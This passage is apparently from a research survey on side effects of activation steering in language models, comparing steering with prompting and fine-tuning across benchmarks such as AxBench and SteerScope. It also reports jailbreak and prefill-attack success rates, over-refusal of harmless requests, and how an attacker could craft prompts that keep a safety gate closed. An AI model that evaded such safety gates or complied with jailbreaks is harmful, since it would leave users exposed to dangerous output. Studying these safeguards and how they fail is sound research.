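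Anthropic attributed this to the way researchers label features. A label describes the texts in which a feature is active, but strengthening the feature may also affect other topics, or push in a different direction from the one its name suggests. Some wide effects were useful. Two features, for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine categories tested, though the neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy on the same questions. The study covered 29 features out of millions. It estimated each probability from ten samples, so small differences could be noise.

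In both this study and *SteeringSafety*, the researchers detected side effects by testing for each one separately. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), Raedler, Li and colleagues steered pretrained and fine-tuned models against stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. The aggregate on-target scores did not reveal this difference.

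These invented figures show how that can happen:

| | Stereotypical | Non-stereotypical | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Steered, pretrained model | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Steered, fine-tuned model | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Both models improve from 30% to 40% when scored by their share of non-stereotypical answers. But the fine-tuned model gives as many stereotypical answers as before, and its additional non-stereotypical answers all replace unrelated ones. Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning confines activations to fewer directions, which would link unrelated behaviours and make steering less precise. If this is right, results from pretrained models will understate the side effects in the fine-tuned models that people use.

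## Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Accepting the side effects of steering makes sense only if no less damaging method produces the intended change. A developer who wants a model to mention weddings can ask for them in the prompt or fine-tune the weights on examples. The original activation addition experiments included one small comparison with prompting, which favoured steering because the wedding vector disturbed unrelated text less than adding the word "weddings" to the prompt did. Larger comparisons since then have mostly favoured prompting.

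### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models. The concepts are labels of sparse-autoencoder features, and the task is to work a concept into answers to ordinary requests. The prompting method puts an instruction before each request, whereas a steered model receives only the request. In an example from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the instruction is to mention programming constructs even where they are irrelevant, and the request is for help with making a cake.

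AxBench's overall score is the harmonic mean of a judge model's scores for concept (C), relevance (R) and fluency (F), each from 0 to 2:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strengths that gave the best overall score on five requests, then reported the score on five others. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists the results for the version of the benchmark that steers at layer 20. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices, and ReFT-r1 is a steering vector learned by training.

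| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting scored three to four times as high as difference of means, the method in this table closest to activation addition. The low score could come from fluent answers that never mention the concept or from incoherent answers full of it, since both score zero.

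The overall score also covers only two kinds of side effect, and it measures one of them, relevance, loosely. The relevance judge considers only the topic of an answer and ignores how informative it is. If a user asks for the total of a restaurant bill, a model steered toward the concept "baseball" could give the wrong total, add a remark about baseball and still get full marks. The score would not detect a loss of mathematical ability, a new social bias or a greater willingness to help with dangerous requests.

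The ranking of steering methods depends partly on how well researchers set them up. *Steering LLMs?* used labelled data to choose better sparse-autoencoder features, which brought their score close to LoRA's but not to prompting's.

Some newer methods score higher than prompting on AxBench. One of them, A-PSR, by Heyman and Vandeputte, scored 0.871 on the smaller model and 1.120 on the larger. It adds a learned vector at every layer, with a strength that varies by token, and is trained to copy the changes that an instruction makes to the activations. Its lead over prompting came from stronger expression of the concept. On the 2B model, its answers also became noticeably less relevant, so a method can score higher than prompting on AxBench while causing larger side effects.

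### Eleven side effects on one scale

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, a test suite that measures side effects much more broadly. Eleven of its 15 metrics measure side effects, one measures how clearly answers express the concept, and the other three concern prompts in other languages and dependence on training data. The team compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B: 19 that edit activations, two kinds of prompt, and two kinds of fine-tuning. They ran methods with adjustable strength at up to 14 strengths, so each of these methods produces a curve.

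To plot a curve, the researchers have to turn eleven side effects into one number. For each metric, they take the change from the unsteered model, count it as positive if things got worse, and divide it by the width of the metric's scale. They then average the eleven results. Here is the calculation with invented scores:

| Metric | Unsteered | Steered | Rescaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (0 to 2) | 1.90 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
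| Fluency (0 to 2) | 1.90 | 1.80 | 0.05 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Social bias, ambiguous questions (BBQ) | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Social bias, clear questions (BBQ) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
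| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

The losses add up to 0.55, so the composite side effect is 0.05. On average, the metrics got worse by 5% of their scales.

Improvements cancel losses in this average, so an edit that makes a model answer everything gains on the last metric what it loses on the one before. Some metrics can also fall further than others. Random guessing on MMLU gets about 25% right, so a model that starts at 58% can lose only about 0.33 even if steering destroys its knowledge, while fluency can fall by almost its whole scale. A model too damaged to write usable answers may also stop giving unsafe ones, which would count in its favour. The composite is therefore most useful for comparing moderate edits.

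### The price of a gain in concept expression

On both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline also had a larger composite side effect. In this baseline, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes an instruction for each concept. The "fixed prompt" below is a single sentence that tells the model to include the concept even if it makes no sense.

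The next table covers English requests and concepts that suit ordinary text. It shows how much each method changed the three judged scores, which range from 0 to 2, relative to the unsteered model. Each method is shown at the strength that gave its best overall score. Most rows are averages across 50 concepts, but full fine-tuning covers only 13 on the 2B model and 15 on the 9B model.

| Method | 2B: concept gain | 2B: relevance lost | 2B: fluency lost | 9B: concept gain | 9B: relevance lost | 9B: fluency lost |
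|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Of the methods in the table, difference of means lost the most relevance and fluency for each point of concept expression gained. On the 2B model, it lost 1.7 points of relevance and fluency combined per point gained, compared with 0.4 for A-PSR and 0.13 for the written instruction. On the 9B model, the losses were 1.1, 0.2 and 0.07. Some loss of relevance comes with the task, because an answer about cake that also covers data structures has less room for cake. But the written instruction produced a large gain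 in concept expression with little loss of relevance.

Among the learned methods, A-PSR scored highest overall on AxBench. Over all 500 concepts, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. The table also shows that A-PSR's overall score on the 2B model rose by 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the written instruction, even though A-PSR lost more than four times as much relevance.

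LoRA fine-tuning made the smaller model express the concept more strongly than the written instruction did, but its effect on the larger model was weaker than the instruction's. It also reduced relevance and fluency more than the instruction did on both models.

Yang and colleagues found that trained interventions generally had better trade-offs than directions computed from average activations. They suggest that training gives a method feedback on the task, while averaging does not directly limit how the edit changes the output.

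The test included neither of the two 2023 methods, inference-time intervention (ITI) and activation addition, in its original form. ITI and contrastive activation addition appear only in SteerScope's catalogue of known methods, and Yang and colleagues cite activation addition without running it. The test did include difference of means, which is closely related to both kinds of activation addition but averages over 72 pairs of answers per concept instead of using one pair of prompts. It included no method as closely related to ITI. AUSteer also selects individual components to edit, and it failed to raise concept expression on either model, but it works too differently from ITI for that failure to be evidence against ITI.

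### Other languages, and edits that help

Researchers usually test a steering vector in the language they used to make it. Yang and colleagues also tried requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and compared each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language. On the 2B model, difference of means raised concept expression by 0.31 points in these languages, the same as in English. But the loss of relevance more than doubled, from 0.27 in English to 0.61, and so did the loss of fluency, from 0.26 to 0.58.

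Of the 13 methods with a clear effect on that model, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and nine reduced fluency more. With the written instruction, the loss of relevance was 0.11 in English and 0.20 in the other languages, and fluency hardly changed. A developer who calibrates a vector on English text could therefore see the intended effect persist in Korean and miss the extra damage.

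To learn why some weak edits had improved off-target measures, Yang and colleagues reversed the steering directions on the 2B model and measured MMLU again. Some of the gains disappeared and others turned into losses. This rules out the idea that any small disturbance helps, as slight noise sometimes does in other systems. They conclude that the injected concept interacts with the ability that MMLU measures. But reversing a small edit roughly reverses its effect, whatever the direction represents, so even a random vector that happened to help would do harm when reversed. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the steering directions with many random vectors. The test also covered only one benchmark and the smaller model.

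### Objections to the ranking

Equal weights are an arbitrary choice, since a tutoring company, for example, cares more about mathematics than about refusals. To test whether the choice affected the result, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked for each set whether any other method beat the written instruction on both concept expression and the composite side effect.

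| How the random weights fell | 2B: no method beat the instruction | 9B: no method beat the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| Any mixture equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Mostly on a few metrics | 88.6% | 92.1% |

The result is solid for anyone who cares about a broad range of abilities, but less so for someone who cares about only one or two. No other method does better than the prompt on both concept expression and damage, but this is only modest evidence for prompting, because the same is true of whichever method expresses the concept most strongly, however much damage it does. The damage per point of intended change is better evidence for the prompt.

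The choice of layer may have worsened the results for difference of means. Every method that edits a single place in the model did so at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model and 48% of the way through the 9B model. Raj's best layers for contrastive activation addition were mostly near or before the middle of the model, so layer 20 is probably too late in the 2B model. It is a more reasonable choice in the 9B model, where difference of means did somewhat better but still caused far more off-target damage than the instruction. Methods that edit several layers, such as A-PSR, were not restricted to layer 20.

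The concepts suit prompting well because they are mostly topics to mention, which a model trained to follow instructions can do when asked. Making the model less sycophantic or more truthful is a different kind of task. The training examples may also have put the other methods at a disadvantage. The language model that wrote them was told to include the concept even if that made the text somewhat less coherent, so a vector or a fine-tuned model could learn the incoherence along with the concept.

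Gemma 2 is also old and small by the standards of late 2026. Model size matters here because the written instruction and A-PSR each reduced relevance less than half as much in the 9B model as in the 2B model. The results don't show which method would improve more with a much larger model.

Finally, the judged scores are rough. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.58 with those of five human raters on AxBench answers, about the same as the raters' agreement with one another (0.57). Averages over many answers can still separate methods as far apart as difference of means and prompting, but a small gap between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

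Heyman and Vandeputte ran a check that avoids several of these problems. They steered two Llama models and Qwen2.5 7B towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For the Qwen model and the larger Llama model, they used the layers that earlier work had found most effective. They adjusted the strength of each method until a judge model rated its answers as coherent as those of a prompted model. The table shows how strongly the answers expressed the traits, on a scale from 0 to 100.

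| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| A-PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

At equal coherence, difference of means produced between a third and a half of the effect of prompting, so the poor result in SteerScope isn't just due to Gemma 2, layer 20 or the list of concepts. The edits in the third row add the same vector to every token, as contrastive activation addition does, but training at every layer made them about as good as prompting. The comparison covers only one side effect, coherence, so it doesn't contradict SteerScope's finding that learned methods do more off-target damage when eleven side effects are measured.

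### Prompting as an activation edit

An instruction also changes a model's activations, so the difference in off-target damage between prompting and steering must come from how each changes them. Heyman and Vandeputte ran a model on the same answer with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a standard steering vector changes them by the same amount at every token.

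Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out when an edit can reproduce the effect of a prompt on an attention head. A head outputs a weighted average of values from earlier tokens. Suppose the last token of a question has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, and the other tokens have a combined weight of 3 and a value of 0, so the output is 2/4, or 0.5. Adding an instruction token with a weight of 2 and a value of 5 raises the output to (2 + 10)/6, or 2. Without the instruction, editing the last token of the question to have a weight of 3 and a value of 4 gives the same output, 12/6.

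The weights depend on which token is attending, so an edit that matches the prompt's effect for one later token may not match it for another. Zhu and Zhu proved that one fixed edit exactly matches the effect for a family of attending tokens, and that the error for other tokens grows at most in proportion to their distance from that family. The proof covers one layer, with the rest of the context held fixed. It shows that steering can in principle reproduce a prompt's effect at that point in the model, but not that a difference of means will find the right edit.

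### The case for and against prompting as the baseline

Prompting is the natural baseline for developers to compare with activation editing. It is easy to try and does not require access to a model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models rarely provide. If a sentence in the prompt has the same effect with less damage, developers have little reason to edit activations.

*Steering LLMs?* notes that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because the companies that build these models train them to follow instructions. This doesn't matter to a developer, who benefits from that training without extra work, but it does matter to a researcher who wants to know whether a direction inside the model controls a behaviour. Finding a good prompt doesn't answer that question.

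Prompts also have weaknesses that these benchmarks don't test. Text from a user or a malicious web page can override an instruction, and some behaviours are hard to produce reliably with an instruction. Prompting can also appear to do little damage because it has little effect. In the Auto Steer tests by Sprejer and colleagues, for example, prompting didn't reduce accuracy but hardly changed the 70B model's behaviour. The tests don't show how much accuracy would have dropped with a prompt forceful enough to change behaviour as much as Auto Steer did.

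A prompt has no numerical strength setting, but SteerScope's two prompts show that wording can crudely control strength. On the 9B model, the blunt fixed prompt produced the largest concept gain of any method, 1.45 points, but lost 13 times as much relevance as the written instruction. A steering vector offers many settings in between, which Yang and colleagues consider its main remaining advantage. How useful those settings are depends on the trade-off between concept gain and relevance at each one, and this trade-off was poor for difference of means.

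The evidence is mixed. Zhu and Zhu steered four models on five tasks and found that brief edits, sometimes at a single token, had trade-offs competitive with those of prompting, and better in some settings.

Developers can also combine steering with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on formatting rules with four models of up to 9 billion parameters. With only a trained constant vector at one layer, the models followed the rules 11 to 19% of the time, compared with 7 to 12% without steering. The rate stayed low partly because some rules specify a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single vector for the whole type of rule can't convey it. Adding the same kind of vector to a prompted model raised its success rate by 6 to 16 percentage points but lowered coherence by 0.5 to 4.2 points out of 100.

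## Trials of methods meant to reduce side effects

Inference-time intervention (ITI) and contrastive activation addition (CAA) add the same vector at every token they steer. One obvious remedy is to steer only the tokens that need it. A-PSR learns a strength for each token by imitating a prompt, but a simple classifier can also do the job. Other remedies edit fewer coordinates of each activation, or train the model beforehand to tolerate the edit. (Geometric corrections such as FishBack change the vector's direction instead.)

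### Steering only some tokens

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describe a gate called DSAS, which a team at Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona first released in December 2025. For a method that adds a vector v at strength α, the gated edit is

h′ = h + α g(h) v, with g(h) = σ(θ · h + b)

The gate g is a linear probe that estimates, from 0 to 1, how much an activation resembles those from text with the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic comments. Suppose θ is (2, −1), b is −1, v is (−3, 1) and α is 1. For a token with the activation (2, 1), the probe's sum is 2 and g is 0.88, so the edit adds (−2.64, 0.88). For a token with the activation (0, 2), the sum is −3 and g is 0.05, so the edit adds only (−0.14, 0.05).

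The team trained the gate on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Nobody had labelled which words made a sentence toxic, so the team trained it on each sentence's average activation and then applied it to individual tokens.

They tested DSAS on toxic prompts and measured side effects mainly by perplexity on Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on MMLU. They compared whole curves over steering strength. At any given level of toxicity, the gated versions of CAA and ITI had lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy than the ungated ones. They also reported the lowest toxicity each method reached while perplexity rose by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 3%:

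| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| ITI | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

CAST is an earlier gate that is either fully open or fully closed.

The gate helped in every case, but these side-effect tests are easy. Encyclopedia sentences and exam questions look nothing like toxic text, so a toxicity gate should stay nearly closed on them. A harder test would be a question about the history of a slur or a request to sort abusive comments, because the gate might open when the user needs an accurate answer.

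DSAS also doesn't make steering less disruptive where the gate is open. In a demonstration, the team steered a model away from bananas. When the prompt was the start of a fairy tale, the model switched to talking about computer code under CAA alone, but continued the story under CAA with DSAS, even at twice the strength. But when the prompt was about a monkey that eats bananas, the model under CAA with DSAS avoided the fruit by drifting into nonsense about text files.

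*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, from Tara Research, the Technical University of Munich and Mila, tested gated steering in longer conversations. A malicious system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to be dishonest or dismissive, and steering was meant to counteract the prompt. The two gated methods leave an activation alone if its value along the steering direction, ρ, is at or above a boundary m. Below the boundary, StTP moves ρ to a fixed target s, while StMP adds 2α(m − ρ) to ρ, which reflects it across the boundary when α = 1.

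With a boundary of 2, a target of 5 and α = 1, and with a uniform edit that adds 4 for comparison, three tokens would move like this:

| Reading before | Uniform edit | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 1.9 | 5.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The middle row shows that StTP damaged Llama's general abilities when steering for honesty because it pushed neutral tokens just below the boundary all the way to the target. StMP hardly moves such tokens, so misjudging them does little harm.

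In the conversations, one copy of the model played the steered assistant and another played the user. The 20 conversations about honesty had five turns each, and the 40 about compassion had ten. All three methods restored the intended trait. The assistant repeated earlier sentences and phrases most under uniform steering and least under StMP. Under uniform steering, it also became less coherent as the compassion conversations went on.

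Each method was tested at only one setting, chosen for the strongest effect that kept at least 90% of normal coherence, so the methods were not compared at equal on-target effect. On MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, StTP raised the score from 53.6% to 81.2% and StMP to 75.5%. Part of StMP's advantage in preserving abilities may therefore come from steering less. The tests measured coherence, repetition and performance on three capability benchmarks, but did not check whether a model steered towards compassion also became more sycophantic.

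### When the gate is wrong

In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards refusing harmful requests, using a classifier to decide which prompts to steer. They measured how often the classifier missed a harmful request, which leaves the model unsteered, and how often it flagged a harmless one, which brings the side effects back.

A linear probe inside the model classified only 80% of the questions in MT-Bench, a set of 80 ordinary conversational tasks, as safe. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier about as large as the model, classified all of them as safe. On a set of prompts meant to elicit bad behaviour, the probe flagged 67% as unsafe and Llama Guard 2 flagged 70%. Some of the unflagged prompts were ambiguous, such as requests for fiction about a crime, so failing to flag a prompt was not always a mistake.

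An average score can hide the effect of false alarms. At the highest strength tested, steering every prompt lowered the MT-Bench score by 1.9 points. If a gate triggered steering on a random fifth of harmless questions, the overall score would fall by about 0.4 points, but the answers to those questions would still score about 1.9 points lower on average.

DSAS fails more gradually. If its probe can't separate toxic from harmless text, g stays near 0.5 and every token gets about half the edit. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues see this as a safe fallback because the method then behaves like ordinary steering, but it also has the same side effects. In the banana test, they skipped layers where the probe's accuracy was below 75%.

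Gating also requires the target to look different from ordinary text, and Siu and colleagues had trouble with this for social bias. Attackers can also exploit a safety gate by writing a prompt that keeps it closed, which disables the protection. Stickland and colleagues left the robustness of their classifiers to such attacks for future work.

### Editing fewer coordinates

ITI edits only selected heads, on the idea that a narrower edit does less damage. AUSteer, from *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), narrows the edit to single coordinates. It builds on the fact that a weight matrix multiplies each coordinate of its input by one column of weights and adds up the results. Changing one coordinate changes how much of one column enters the sum, and different columns favour different output words.

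To choose coordinates, they run the model on pairs of right and wrong answers and count how often each coordinate is higher for the right one. They keep at most 100 of the most consistent coordinates and scale them:

x′ = x + αrx

Here r is the share of pairs in which the coordinate is higher for the right answer. If r is 0.8 and α is 10, a value of 0.5 becomes 4.5. For coordinates that are usually higher for the wrong answer, r is the share of pairs where that holds, and the added term is negative. The best values of α ranged from 8 to 100, so the few coordinates that AUSteer edits grew several times larger or changed sign.

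The researchers, at Nanyang Technological University and Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency, tuned every method separately for each task. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of common-sense and mathematics questions. The AUSteer results are for the version that edits feed-forward blocks.

| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 56.0% | 78.2% | 78.6% |
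| ITI | 59.0% | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| CAA | 58.5% | 81.1% | 80.6% |
| AUSteer | 61.3% | 84.0% | 81.5% |

These gains are all on-target, because the models were answering the kinds of question they had been steered to answer. The paper's best evidence for narrow edits is also on-target. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, Llama 2 scored 70.8% without steering and 82.8% with fewer than 100 coordinates edited. Editing more coordinates gradually removed the gain but did almost no measurable harm. The score was 77.2% with 200 coordinates, 70.8% with 1,000 and 70.4% with 10,000, which is only two questions out of 500 below the unsteered model.

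AUSteer's effect on unrelated abilities is unknown. Three people rated its text out of 5 for fluency and diversity, and its scores were within 0.2 points of those of rival methods, but the published ratings include no unsteered model. The coordinates selected for the study's seven tasks overlapped very little, so an edit for one task could plausibly leave the others unaffected. Feng and colleagues did not test this by running each edited model on the other six tasks. AUSteer also failed to raise concept expression in SteerScope, which casts doubt on how widely it works.

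Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, give a better test of whether narrower edits do less damage. The team, from the University of Kentucky and Dalhousie University, added two filters to an existing token gate:

h′ = h + α g(h) (a ⊙ c(h)) ⊙ v

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and a and c are vectors of ones and zeros. The filter a is fixed in advance and keeps only coordinates that reliably distinguish wanted from unwanted text. The filter c is recomputed for every token and keeps only coordinates whose current value is more typical of unwanted text.

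Suppose a coordinate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text. A value of 1.5 is 2.7 times as likely in toxic text as in harmless text, so GAPS edits it. A value of 0.4 is more likely in harmless text, so GAPS does not change it. CAA would push it further in the harmless direction, which does little to reduce toxicity and moves the activation further from its usual range.

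The table shows the share of toxic continuations under the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as in the DSAS trial. Here, the MMLU score is the average probability of the correct answer.

| Gates used | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS and fixed filter | 2.06% | 3.18% |
| DSAS and changing filter | 1.26% | 1.86% |
| DSAS and both filters (GAPS) | 0.48% | 2.32% |

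This gives qualified support to the idea of narrower edits. The fixed filter improved the result in six of eight combinations of model, token gate and task, so leaving out uninformative coordinates usually helps. But the changing filter did better than the fixed one in seven of the eight, so avoiding unnecessary pushes seems to matter more than finding the coordinates where a concept is stored.

The 0.48% figure makes the result look slightly better than it is, because that setting also had higher perplexity than DSAS alone (16.5 against 15.8). The changing filter by itself is clearer evidence, because it reduced toxicity from 3.52% to 1.26% while perplexity fell to 15.3 and the MMLU score barely changed.

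Fereidouni and colleagues also plotted curves, in which adding both filters gave the same or lower perplexity at equal toxicity on both models. MMLU scores improved clearly on Gemma but hardly changed on Qwen. When the task was to stop the model from mentioning things such as footballs or clouds, the filters improved MMLU scores on Qwen but not on Gemma. The researchers measured side effects only by perplexity and MMLU, which can both miss damage to long answers.

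The trial is also an outside check on DSAS. Both DSAS and CAST generally gave a better trade-off than ungated steering, but neither was clearly better than the other. With CAST alone, toxicity was 3.70% on Gemma and 3.56% on Qwen, so DSAS's large lead over CAST on Gemma 2 did not reappear. At high strengths in the concept-removal task, CAST lowered Qwen's MMLU score more than ungated steering did. Adding the GAPS filters did not fully fix this, because they act only after the token gate.

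GAPS can also edit too often, because it assumes that wanted and unwanted text are equally common. In the example, a coordinate at 1.5 has a 73% chance of coming from toxic text under that assumption, but less than a 3% chance if only 1% of a service's text is toxic. A developer could correct for this by changing the assumed shares, but the trial did not test this correction.

### Training the model to tolerate steering

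Vectors can also do less harm if the model has learned to work normally while steered. Stickland and colleagues, at New York University and Anthropic, introduced this idea in June 2024 under the name KL-then-steer. It has three steps:

1. Make many steering vectors from sentences about unpleasant subjects, such as crime or anger, and harmless ones, such as tennis.
2. Fine-tune the model on ordinary requests while adding these vectors at random strengths. The training loss is the KL divergence between the steered model's predictions and those of the original, unsteered model.
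3. Steer the fine-tuned model with the vector for the behaviour that needs changing.

Steering remained useful even after the model was trained to ignore it. The vectors still affected its answers to prompts designed to defeat its safety training, apparently because the training to ignore steering used only ordinary requests, which look quite different.

The trial compared the original and fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B Chat at several strengths. In the table, "prefill attacks" start the model's answer with the opening of a harmful reply written by another model.

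| Strength | Model | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Prefill attacks that succeeded | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| 0 | Fine-tuned | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| −0.5 | Original | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| −0.5 | Fine-tuned | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| −0.75 | Original | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| −0.75 | Fine-tuned | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

The last two rows have the same on-target effect, so they can be compared directly. Steering lowered the original model's MT-Bench score by 1.86 points. The fine-tuned model, when steered, scored 1.36 points below the original model's unsteered score, so the training avoided about a quarter of the damage. At −0.5 it avoided most of the damage, but there the original model was safer on one attack measure and the fine-tuned model was safer on the other.

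Two options that take less compute did about as well or better. Steering the original model only on prompts that Llama Guard 2 flagged worked about as well as steering the fine-tuned model on every prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good and bad answers cut successful jailbreaks to 14.3% with an MT-Bench score of 6.43, which no steered model in the table matches. Stickland's team concluded that steering was a useful addition to fine-tuning, not a replacement for it.

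KL-then-steer has the advantage that one round of training can serve several vectors. When steered with a vector against sycophancy, the same fine-tuned model also chose the user's suggested answer less often than the original model did at the same strength, and it answered more questions correctly. However, the trial measured general quality and accuracy on TruthfulQA, not changes in other behaviours.

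In later work, Entesari and colleagues keep the model's weights frozen and apply the KL penalty to the vectors, which they optimise separately for each prompt. Their method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, with coherence and diversity similar to those from generating many answers and picking the best.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, replace the feed-forward block at the steering layer with a wider network in which few units are active at once. They train only this replacement, while steering it, using a loss that rewards the target behaviour and KL penalties that protect chosen other behaviours. Then they freeze it and fit ordinary steering vectors to it.

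They steered for corrigibility while trying to preserve refusal of harmful requests. With a trained steering vector, Gemma 3 4B complied with 42.5% of harmful requests before the replacement and 14.4% after it, with little change in corrigibility. On Gemma 3 12B, compliance fell from 35.0% to 12.9% and corrigibility rose. The requests came from three datasets not used in training, so the protection extended beyond familiar prompts. However, all the comparisons used a single steering strength, and a developer has to know in advance which behaviours need protecting. That is hard because Ong and colleagues found side effects to be common across 67 behaviours.

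The newest approach builds steering into the model during training. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch with a separate control input. During training, this input indicated which of 844 features the next stretch of text would contain, so the model learned to rely on it. The text can't alter the control signal, which makes it harder for a hostile prompt to override. The control input steered the model more strongly than prompts or activation edits steered comparable open models, and the model's writing stayed fluent. But developers have to choose this design before training, so it can't be used to steer an existing model.

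## Whether selectivity has been tested systematically

Most trials of remedies measured side effects with perplexity and MMLU. Two papers had already criticised how researchers evaluate steering. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) reported that steering often lowered a model's performance considerably, and that many papers either did not measure this loss or used measures that understated it. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) objected that researchers relied on subjective demonstrations. It called for test prompts close to real use, attention to the model's probabilities, scores comparable across behaviours, and baselines.

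Better benchmarks and baselines can show that a steered model has become less capable, but researchers can detect that steering has changed a behaviour close to the target only if they test that behaviour too.

### Three levels of selectivity

Goyal and Daumé distinguish three levels of selectivity. Suppose a developer steers a model to refuse fewer harmless requests:

- **General:** unrelated abilities survive. The model still writes fluently and does arithmetic.
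- **Control:** closely related behaviour survives. The model still refuses harmful requests.
- **Robust:** the related behaviour also survives when the inputs change. The model still refuses harmful requests that come with text designed to defeat its safety training.

Many papers test whether a vector still works on new kinds of prompt, as Tan and colleagues did. These tests measure the target behaviour, so they do not show whether steering also changes behaviour it should leave alone.

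Goyal and Daumé checked which levels twelve earlier methods and benchmarks had covered. Their table includes DiffMean and PartialOrth, which change how often a model refuses, and RepE, which takes its directions from the main ways in which activations vary. It also includes ReFT, RePS and HyperSteer, which train their edits, and SAE-TS, which aims vectors at sparse-autoencoder features.

| Earlier work | General | Control | Robust |
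|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, activation addition, AxBench, SAE-TS, a benchmark of interpretability methods | Coherence | No | No |
| CAA, DiffMean | Benchmark performance | No | No |
| RepE | Benchmark performance | Partly | No |
| PartialOrth | No | Yes | No |
| ReFT, RePS, HyperSteer | No | No | No |

The table slightly understates what the founding papers tested. The ITI and activation addition papers also tested knowledge, and the CAA paper's test of a sycophancy vector on popular misconceptions is arguably a control test. Including these tests wouldn't change the last column, because none of the three papers tested whether a neighbouring behaviour survived hostile or misleading inputs.

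### Fewer needless refusals

Goyal and Daumé then tested all three levels, using five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The methods were difference of means, a linear probe, two kinds of trained vector, and PartialOrth, which removes a direction from the activations instead of adding one. They used 256 training examples and 100 validation examples. In the main experiment, the training examples included refusals of harmful requests, to make each edit more likely to preserve those refusals.

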